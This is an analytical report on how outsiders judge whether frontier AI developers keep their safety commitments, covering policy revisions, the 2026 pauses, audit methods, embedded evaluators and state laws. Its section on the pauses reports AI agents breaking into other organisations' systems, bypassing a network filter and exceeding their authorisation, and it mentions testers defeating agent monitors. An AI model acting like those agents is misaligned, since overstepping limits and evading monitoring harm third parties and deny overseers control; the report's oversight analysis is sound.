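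The revision divided people who follow the company closely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change argues that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise in the first place, and that the policy read as an unconditional one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders consider the commitment broken, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

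Both the insider and the commenter have a point. Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy, so using that right wasn't a breach. But people who trusted the pledge could reasonably read "we will pause" as a firm promise, and they have good reason to give less weight to the company's next pledge.

### Weaker clauses at other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made their own commitments conditional. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2025) reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause less alarming than unconditional permission to follow competitors, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it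 had met them.

Stelling and colleagues point out that an earlier version of OpenAI's framework also set up a team effort to find new categories of risk. The current version has no such process.

Google DeepMind changed its framework in several ways between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 committed the company to updating its safety arguments after further tests, whereas version 3.0 allows it to do so if monitoring makes this seem necessary. The wording of one threshold changed from a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024 to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. The company also removed the names of the three internal councils that had governed the framework, and added a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

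Stelling and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind and xAI for publishing these changes without a log or an explanation. Some of the changes could be improvements. For example, a threshold can be too narrow if it relies on a fixed list of cases. The Future of Life Institute credits the revised Google DeepMind framework for covering more topics, including manipulation and the company's internal use of its models. But the institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

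Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the threats in its framework. If a competitor has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model might not meet the threshold. The reviewers found that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments too, and criticised its framework for narrowing the range of risks it covers.

A serious argument for such clauses is that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, warns of this. The same reasoning has shaped the companies' recent calls for restraint. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all endorsed slowing or pausing development in some circumstances, but the institute notes that none has committed to moving first.

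The reviewers object that every developer can use the same excuse. Suppose two developers each promise four weeks of testing but reserve the right to match a less careful rival. If one is in a hurry and cuts its testing to three weeks, the other can do the same, and then neither has a reason to go back to four. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That may explain the severe language, but it doesn't affect the comparison of the old and new wording, which anyone can repeat.

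### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they could have continued, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of these decisions don't seem to have followed from a written commitment, although at first they look like the clearest examples of developers keeping commitments to their own disadvantage.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. It paused any internal work on the model that was not being done under stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It kept its largest planned run of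 this kind on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI (2026) recounts in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI imposed a second round of restrictions in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably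 kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

| Decision | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, early August | Possibly. Its framework calls for a halt in development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out |
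| OpenAI's two-week training pause, August | Unclear. The same rule might have applied, but the pause also followed the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | Apparently not. An agent's behaviour prompted it, while the halting rule depends on a model's abilities |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently not. Managers seem to have acted on worrying test results |
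| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training | Apparently not. The incidents didn't match either situation in which its policy requires delay |

In the policy then in force, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its firm commitments didn't cover. It had added similar language in April, when it clarified that it was always free to pause. That wording was consistent with both pausing, as Anthropic did that summer, and continuing.

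These decisions are still valuable evidence about enforced practice. OpenAI gave up a planned launch within a week of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have looked for a way to release its model. But ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision, because a model that exceeds its authority can harm its developer's customers and expose the company to lawsuits. The attack on Hugging Face had also drawn a great deal of public attention, and a lapse that drew less might not produce the same restraint.

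Whether a rule required each decision matters, because managers who pause voluntarily are free to resume. OpenAI has committed to restart training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, but the company itself will decide whether it is confident enough. The invented developer Pell similarly had good practices that no outsider could hold it to. A rater should credit OpenAI for what it did in September but not record it as a kept promise, because a voluntary act and a kept promise support different predictions about what the company would do under new management.

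The August case also shows that compliance with even a strict rule is hard to establish. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with its most powerful cyber abilities limited to a small group. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the safeguards met the framework's standard. If they did, OpenAI kept its commitment and accepted a delay of some weeks, but if not, the release was a breach.

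### Promises that outsiders can't check

Some companies word their commitments in ways that make them impossible to break. The final version of xAI's framework has many examples. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents and "may" notify the authorities, so it would comply even if it did neither. Pell's phrase "as appropriate" has the same effect.

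Other commitments are precise, but checking them requires secret evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic published a long list of security measures planned for its third level. It intended to require more than one person's approval for access to model weights, sweep its offices for listening devices, and plant fake model weights to catch intruders. It described these plans as non-binding, so dropping some of them would not have broken a promise. Even if the plans had been binding, an outsider could hardly have verified them, because fake weights, for example, no longer work as a trap once an attacker knows which ones they are.

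Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's new pause pledge either. One condition is that the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, and the obligation ends when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. An outsider might estimate the lead from published test results, but those don't cover unreleased models, and the company's beliefs are even harder to establish. The old trigger also relied on internal measurements of a model's abilities, but it didn't require Anthropic to know about its rivals' secret projects.

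When outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment, a rater shouldn't score it as kept merely because nobody has found a breach. The company can fix vague wording by writing a firmer promise. Where the evidence is secret, the wording may be fine, and the company can instead let someone trustworthy examine the evidence in private.

### Whether to count a revision as a breach

How a rater counts rewritten promises can change a company's record considerably. Suppose a developer makes 20 promises, of which 16 are easy to keep and four are hard. It keeps all the easy ones. Of the hard ones, it keeps one, breaks one and rewrites two before they apply. If the rater ignores the rewritten promises, the company has kept 17 of 18, or 94%. If the rater counts them as breaches, the company has kept 17 of 20, or 85%. But only the four hard promises show how the company behaves under pressure,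 and it kept one of them.

One argument against counting revisions as breaches is that companies knew little when they wrote the first frameworks. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy when its models were mostly chat programs, and some of its rules turned out to be bad. A company penalized for revising its policy might keep running outdated tests because it had promised to, or write promises so vague that they never need revising. Stelling and colleagues observe that flexibility is useful if a framework is a tool for a company's own learning, but a weakness if outsiders use the framework to hold the company to account. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning.

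The case for keeping commitments unchanged is that people need a promise most when it has become hard to keep. If a company can withdraw its commitment at that point, outsiders gain little from having it in writing. Employees may have joined the company because of the pledge, other developers may have copied it, and lawmakers may have put off stricter rules because they thought the company had already bound itself. A revision can let all of these people down even if it is open, well argued and permitted by the policy.

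Raters who score only the current text of a company's commitments don't fully capture how the company has changed them. SaferAI lowered the scores of Google DeepMind and xAI when they weakened particular clauses, but someone reading only the current text couldn't tell a company that had weakened a promise from one that had never made it. A separate record of revisions would preserve that difference. It could include the old and new wording, the company's explanation, whether the change made the rule stricter or looser, and how soon the old rule would have applied. Anthropic would do well on openness, since it publishes marked-up versions and a log of its changes, and less well on how often it has loosened a rule shortly before the rule would have applied.

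I would not call a revision a breach if the company announced it before the condition arose and explained it. But its revisions would be much more credible if it applied looser rules only to models it hasn't started to train. It could still correct a bad rule, and it could tighten one immediately. With such a policy in place in March 2025, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to define the next level's tests, but it would probably have had to keep that promise for the models it released in May.

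## How auditors test whether a rule is followed

Outsiders know about most broken commitments because the developer admitted them, as Anthropic did with its late tests, or because anyone could check, as with the deadline for publishing a framework. Auditors can ask for records the public never sees. They make two separate findings about a control, their term for any rule, routine or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when staff carry it out as written. It has operating effectiveness if tested instances over a period show that staff did carry it out.

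Software and cloud companies commission SOC 2 reports from accounting firms to reassure customers about security and, optionally, related matters such as privacy. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, often six to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated throughout. It also lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

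Suppose a company has a rule that it closes departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the procedure and checks that somebody is responsible for it and that the system can do what it describes. For a Type II report, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the period, picks 25 of them, and compares each person's departure date with the date their account closed. Harrow, the invented developer that had an excellent policy but skipped four tests, would have passed a Type I audit of its testing, but a Type II audit would have found skipped tests.

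SOC 2's criteria concern information systems, so neither type of report shows whether a model is dangerous. The public also learns little from these reports. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that technology companies advertise their SOC 2 status but show the report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

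### Auditing one rule

Suppose Harrow's board learns about the skipped tests and adopts a rule that the safety team must sign off before any release. A year later, the board hires an auditor to check whether staff followed it.

The auditor first has to turn the rule into something that a record can confirm or contradict. That means settling whether previews and internal use count as releases, and whether "the safety team" means its head or whoever is on duty. The auditor and Harrow agree on this wording:

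> Before anyone outside the team that trained a model can use it, one of three named members of the safety team must approve that exact version in the release system.

The auditors and Harrow should agree on what counts as a release before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise, if the auditors found a gap, Harrow could argue that a preview was not a release.

Next, the auditor needs a list of every release. Harrow's managers supply one that names five models. The auditor compares it with evidence the managers didn't prepare, such as server logs and customers' bills, and finds a sixth model, which Harrow gave to a few large customers in September. If the auditor had relied on the managers' list, they would not have looked for that model's approval.

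For each release, the auditor then obtains the approval, its time, the version it covers, and the time when people outside the training team could first use the model. A timestamp from the release system is better evidence than a memo, which someone could have written afterwards. The auditor also checks that users got the version the safety team approved.

| Release | Approval | First use outside the training team | What the auditor finds |
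|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 February | 5 February | Complied |
| 2 | 20 March | 24 March | Complied |
| 3 | 9 May | 7 May | The approval is dated two days after the release |
| 4 | 1 July | 3 July | Engineers changed the model on 2 July, so nobody had approved the version that users got |
| 5 | None | 18 September | The head of product overruled the safety team the day after a rival's launch |
| 6 | 11 November | 12 November | Complied |

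Interviews help explain the records. The safety researcher who approved the May release says she agreed to it by phone on 6 May and forgot to record her approval, and a colleague's notes support her. The engineers who altered the July model didn't know that changing a model cancelled its approval. The auditor also asks the safety team whether it has ever refused a model and what happened next. A team that has never refused one may have had only good models to review, or it may have learned that refusing is pointless.

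Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may not answer auditors frankly, either because they fear retaliation or because they all gain from a successful launch. Employees do sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. To encourage frank answers, Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

The auditor also looks for ways around the rule. An administrator may be able to publish a model without approval, so the auditor asks who has that power and how often they have used it. The auditor also tries to push a harmless dummy release through the system without approval. If the dummy goes through, only habit and goodwill stop staff from skipping the approval, even if they obtained it for every real release that year.

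The three exceptions need different remedies. In May, the safety team apparently agreed in time and only the record was late. In July, the system let engineers alter an approved model, which is a fault in the control's design. The September release is the most serious, because a manager knowingly overruled the safety team under pressure from a competitor. If Harrow's policy had given the head of product the power to do so, the release would have complied, and the auditor could have criticised only the policy.

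The auditor's report should state the rule as tested, the period covered, how the auditor compiled the list of releases, anything the auditor couldn't examine, and each exception with its cause and the managers' response. A board told only that three of the six releases complied would have an accurate figure, but it might order better record-keeping and leave the head of product's power unchanged.

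### How much a clean sample proves

Auditors usually test samples, because a large company may close accounts or approve payments thousands of times a year. If staff break a rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean sample can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

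| Instances tested, all clean | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A sample of 25 with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in nine. That may be tolerable for old accounts, since other defences will often stop someone from misusing one. Harrow makes six releases a year, so it would need about 50 years of perfect compliance to bring the failure rate compatible with its record down to 1%.

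The 39% for six releases reflects uncertainty about Harrow's underlying tendency to break the rule, and so about next year. An auditor who examines all six of a year's releases knows exactly how many broke the rule that year. The formula also assumes that every release is equally likely to break the rule. But Harrow cuts corners when a rival has just launched, so six clean releases in a year without rival launches would be weak evidence of how it behaves under pressure.

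Sampling also works badly when a single failure could be disastrous. If a developer makes 20 releases and one of them has no approval, an auditor who picks five at random has a 75% chance of missing it. The unapproved release may well be the model that managers were most anxious to launch. Checking the other 15 might take a few more weeks, but that is worthwhile if one of them could help somebody make a weapon.

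An auditor should examine every release of a highly capable model and every waiver and override, but only sample routine events such as minor updates. The sample should include some updates chosen because they look large, in case managers have labelled a major change as minor to avoid a review.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can already obtain a certificate for how it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to do about them, audit itself, and correct any faults. Auditors from a certification body read the organisation's documents, then use interviews and records to check whether the system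 is operating. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors normally return each year until it expires.

The certificate shows that the management system met the standard, but not that any model is safe. Its stated scope may be the whole company or only some of its products. The standard sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities and leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so a company could be certified without a safety framework. Even if the framework is within scope, the certificate doesn't show whether the auditors looked at any release decisions. Homewood and colleagues add that the specialist firms that audit companies against such standards mostly know products built on AI models, not frontier models themselves.

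### Reviews of safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They discuss voluntary reviews, not the audits that some laws require. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would reduce risk enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

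Many of a framework's commitments are too vague to grade as written, so it is better to turn each one into specific controls, as the auditor did with Harrow's rule. For a commitment to keep a model's safety argument accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two people to monitor the argument and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer would test a random set of controls for each commitment. Random sampling is sensible for quarterly reviews but, for the reasons above, too weak for release decisions.

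Another approach is to grade the maturity of each process and set a target level, usually the third of five. This suits work such as forecasting when a model will reach a threshold, which staff can do more or less well. It suits Harrow's rule less well, because the release that bypassed approval broke the rule, however mature the approval process is.

Homewood and colleagues sort the reviewer's evidence into four tiers, which find different things at Harrow:

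| Tier | Examples | What it would show at Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | A safety team exists and has the power to approve releases |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, request tickets | The May approval was late and the September one is missing |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching staff work through a process | Why the head of product overruled the safety team |
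| Technical | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests | Users got an unapproved version in July |

Homewood and colleagues also describe three versions of the whole review. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm uses only structural evidence, the developer announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. Such a review would probably miss every exception at Harrow, but Harrow could still advertise it. In the "comprehensive" version, the accounting firm works with experts in the relevant risks, uses all four tiers and publishes a summary. The developer delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. They suggest repeating the review every 12 months, which is a long time when a developer releases a new model every few months.

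Few organisations have all the skills these audits require. Homewood and colleagues combine the big accounting firms with organisations such as METR because they rate the firms high on compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and the other organisations the other way round.

Developers have reason to worry about giving outside reviewers access. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that occurred through third parties. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises, with a log of what they open.

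### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. Brundage and several of his co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier AI.

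| Level | Access and duration | Confidence | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews. Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in one system, largely on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some access to the model's internals; training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across several teams. Months at least | The conclusion rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
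| 3. High | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring. Several years | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and the auditor would detect most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams. Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

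Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Harrow, a first-level auditor working from the company's own account would probably never hear of the September preview. A second-level auditor reads release checklists and decision records, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a second-level finding, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". This finding covers only one deployment, and the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

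They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

Two of the paper's other proposals address weaknesses in existing certificates. An audit finding would lapse when the model, its safeguards or another condition the finding depended on changed, so a developer couldn't advertise last year's result for this year's model. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models and would be obvious candidates to do the audits.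 They therefore have an interest in the idea succeeding, although the paper also asks for strict limits on auditors.

### What outsiders have checked so far

No developer has published an audit like the one at Harrow, which covered every release decision. The Future of Life Institute's panel found almost no independent review even of companies' own tests.

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the most sustained exception. It published a review of a pilot report in October 2025, and by early November 2026 it had reviewed all or part of three more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 report, lists some of the private evidence METR had. This included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a copy of the report with five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. This is much better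 evidence than a rater gets from a published report. But a reviewer can find a company's account of its risks convincing without establishing that staff followed each rule in the company's policy.

METR has also tested particular controls. According to its list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR did a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Checking the records could have confirmed that the monitoring was switched on, but not that someone could get past it.

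The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to get complete records. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They got a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. Less persistent investigators might have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set.

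Outsiders can also see more than they can publish. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot," in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to speed up too. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

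### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models in training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Their tasks would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Such an evaluator could see an override as it happened instead of having to reconstruct it a year later.

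On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' unnamed sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Talks with Anthropic then became easier. Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

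On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

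Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable report from one of them is weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

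OpenAI was further behind. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, and an auditor would have to take that into account when interviewing OpenAI staff.

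It is too early to judge the embedded evaluators by their results. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's progress came from a separate project that began well before the pledge.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

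- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The agency also repeated some measurements at the other plants, which had kept the old system, and found that 29% of the audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. Some auditors had probably never taken the measurements, since they were often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

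The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the auditors' characters don't explain the difference. The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Gujarat's old system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Auditors needed a certificate and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy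 helped on its own.

AI developers still choose their evaluators. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose such business as well as its fee if Anthropic disliked a report, though this doesn't show that Accenture will soften its findings.

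METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though it accepts free access to their models and credit for using them. An evaluator that developers don't pay can still have a reason to be gentle with them, because it may depend on them for access. METR and Redwood said that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. They also said they had worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

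Under a version of the Gujarat system for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the evaluators, and a second team would repeat some of the evaluators' tests without warning. At their third level, Brundage and colleagues already want the money to come from someone other than the developer. But the comparison has limits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, many auditors and a regulator that could shut a plant down, while frontier AI has a few developers and perhaps even fewer qualified evaluators. A second team can repeat a test if the developer keeps the exact version of the model that was tested, but interviews and judgements about safety arguments are harder to repeat.

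### When the rule is the wrong one

Quill is the invented developer with the useless test. An honest auditor with full access would give Quill a perfect report, because its staff ran the test on every model and kept complete records. Only an adequacy review would show that the test does not protect against a patient user.

Adequacy is harder to assess, partly because the tests are uncertain. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that testing becomes less accurate as systems become more complex, for instance when several agents work together. An auditor can confirm that a developer tested the right model at the right time, but the result may still poorly predict how the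 model will behave for its users.

Harrow's new rule has a similar gap, because it requires the safety team's approval but doesn't specify what evidence the approval must rest on. After the audit, Harrow could lock approved models against changes and stop the head of product from overruling the team. The next year, auditors might then find a valid approval for each of six releases, even if the team had approved every model after an afternoon's testing.

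## How regulators judge and enforce compliance

A law can require an AI developer to publish a safety framework, to follow the framework it has published, or to meet a standard set by the state. Each of the three invented developers would violate a different duty. Pell promises only to test "as appropriate", which would not satisfy a duty to publish a detailed framework. Harrow skipped tests it had promised, which would breach a duty to follow its own framework. Quill kept all its promises but ran a useless test, so only a state standard for tests would catch it.

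American states have concentrated on making developers publish and follow frameworks. The European Union has set a standard, though a loosely worded one.

### California

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, applies in full to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or plan to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

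The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law defines the catastrophic risks a developer must cover as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it doesn't specify the thresholds, how good the safeguards must be, or how much risk is acceptable.

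The state gets most of its evidence from the developers. With each new model, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, outsiders' part in them, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If it redacts a published document, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

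SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the state depends heavily on employees to reveal a skipped test. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. It doesn't protect contractors, even though developers often bring in outsiders to test their models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

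Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court decides whether the company broke the law. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million. For the smallest company the law fully covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California added two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, and bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or auditing a company in which they have an interest. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, each audit report must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. SB 813 creates an optional, higher tier of auditors with state credentials, called independent verification organisations.

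Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so for now an AI developer in California can still assess itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Judges can therefore still examine what the developer did, which is an improvement on the early version if courts tend to accept formal procedures as proof of good conduct. A later draft would have required the state to develop minimum safety standards, but lawmakers removed that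 requirement on 24 August. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works much like SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

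Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's framework requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have relevant experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), and can't have a financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must send the results to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

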